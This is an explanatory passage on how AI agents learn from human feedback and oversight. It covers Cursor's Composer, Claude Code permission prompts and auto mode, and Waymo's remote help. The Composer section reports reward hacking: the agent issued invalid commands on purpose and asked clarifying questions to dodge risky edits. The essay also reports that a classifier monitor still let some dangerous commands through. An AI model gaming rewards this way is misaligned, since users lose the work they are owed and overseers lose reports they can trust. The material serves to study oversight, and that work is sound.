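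### An agent that learned to ask for the wrong reason

People can respond to an agent that carries out longer tasks in more ways than accepting or rejecting its work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes training Cursor's coding agent, Composer, on these responses and producing a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison run with users, the trained agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

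Composer also found ways to collect reward without doing better work. The training process originally discarded examples in which the agent issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task, to avoid the negative reward. Jackson and colleagues fixed the problem by counting invalid commands as failures.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Suppose the reward is 1 for a good edit, −2 for a bad one and 0 for a question. An agent with a 60% chance of making a good edit expects 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2 from editing, so it asks a question instead, even if the programmer knows nothing that would improve its chances. Composer's rate of editing fell sharply until the team noticed and changed the reward.

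In a usage log, this behaviour could look like sensible deference. In theory, an agent deciding whether to ask for help should compare its own chance of error with the human's, but Composer's reward let it avoid penalties without making that comparison. Nothing suggests that Claude Code's questions on complex tasks arose this way, but the example shows why counting questions can't establish that an agent can recognise when it needs help.

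Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to discover with real users than in a simulation, because people with work to do won't put up with them. That seems right for an agent that stops editing code, but less convincing for a security hole that nobody notices, because the code stays in place and training rewards the agent for that.

### Approval by habit

All these methods give too much weight to approvals if people approve things without looking. Permission prompts make this easy, because most commands are harmless and refusing one delays the work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue.

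Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. To measure attention more directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which it was set up never to run. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the study was measuring.

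Only 143 people, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, which uses a classifier to check the agent's actions instead of asking the person, blocked 89% of the same commands.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much an approval reveals. Suppose 1% of commands are dangerous, and people approve 97% of the safe ones and 86.4% of the dangerous ones. Among approved commands, the dangerous share is

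0.01 × 0.864 / (0.01 × 0.864 + 0.99 × 0.97) = 0.9%

so an approval lowers the probability of danger only from 1% to 0.9%. A refusal raises it from 1% to about 4.4%. An agent that trains on both should therefore pay much more attention to refusals. If it instead treats the approvals as expert judgments, it will learn that nearly everything it proposes is safe, including most of the dangerous commands.

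People may be more careful in their own projects than these testers were in a practice environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them. The decline during a session may have causes other than fatigue, such as differences between people who got through many prompts and people who got through few. Anthropic was also testing its own product before making auto mode the default for most of its paid plans on 14 August 2026. Commenting on the announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests for approval don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about protection against malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

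Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. A model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and the comparison covers only flagged sessions. If the safety system flags the two kinds of session for different reasons, the percentages could differ even if the modes were equally safe.

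Programmers approve nearly every command that Claude Code asks to run but reject 39% of the plans it presents. A good plan depends on what the programmer wants, which she usually knows better than the agent, and Claude Code presents plans less often than it asks to run commands. An agent can probably learn more from a rejected plan than from an approved command, although the programmer may reject a plan only because she has changed her mind.

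The change of default makes older observations harder to use. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the earlier default. A researcher who saw only the interruption rate might conclude that the agent had become far more skilled, when the main change was that the software had stopped prompting the user for approval.

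### Remote help for driverless cars

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, said in 2024 that a car can send a question to a remote worker when it meets an unusual situation, such as a confusing set of traffic cones. The worker sees what the car's cameras see and can, for instance, say which lane is closed or propose a path, but doesn't steer. The car's software combines the advice with what its own sensors detect and can decline a suggestion.

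With a warehouse arm like Sirius, the operator's movement always overrides the robot's, whereas Waymo's cars use the human's choice as information. Waymo's approach makes sense when the person understands an odd scene better but the car has a more complete and up-to-date view of nearby traffic. It also limits the harm from delayed video or a careless answer. However, a car may reject good advice for the same reason it needed help.

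Public data on how often self-driving cars ask for help is poor. Companies that test the cars in California have had to report disengagements, which are occasions when the self-driving system is switched off. A car that asks a question and keeps driving itself hasn't disengaged, so those reports can't be used to count requests for help. Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of Cruise, said in 2023 that its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. The number of requests also depends on how long each one lasts. If help took up 3% of driving time, a car would ask about every 17 minutes if each request lasted 30 seconds, or about every six minutes if each lasted ten seconds.

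### Was the interruption right?

Suppose a coding agent is about to rewrite a function, and the programmer stops it and fixes one line herself. All the tests then pass. The log can record when she stepped in, what she changed and whether her change stayed in the code. But nobody can tell from it whether the agent's version would also have passed, or whether it would have fixed a second fault she missed. Bail records similarly don't show what defendants whom judges jailed would have done if released.

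An uninterrupted session is just as hard to judge. The programmer may have checked and approved the agent's work, or she may have been away from her desk. Her later actions, such as undoing an edit the next morning, provide some clues, but only about problems she discovers.

In coding, unlike most other work, it is possible to test whether an interruption made a difference. At a random sample of interruptions, an engineer could copy the whole project, let the agent continue in the copy without the programmer's input, and run the same tests on both versions. If 80 of 100 uninterrupted copies passed and 82 of the interrupted versions did, most of the interruptions would have made little difference to the test results. The engineer could repeat this at random moments when nobody interrupted, with an expert reviewing the agent's next step, to estimate how many necessary interruptions never happened.

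This would work only for tasks the agent can finish inside the copy. The agent can't take back an email or undo a payment, so those steps would need a simulation. The tests must also describe what the programmer wants. If she interrupted because she had decided to build something else, the uninterrupted copy might pass every test and still be useless to her.
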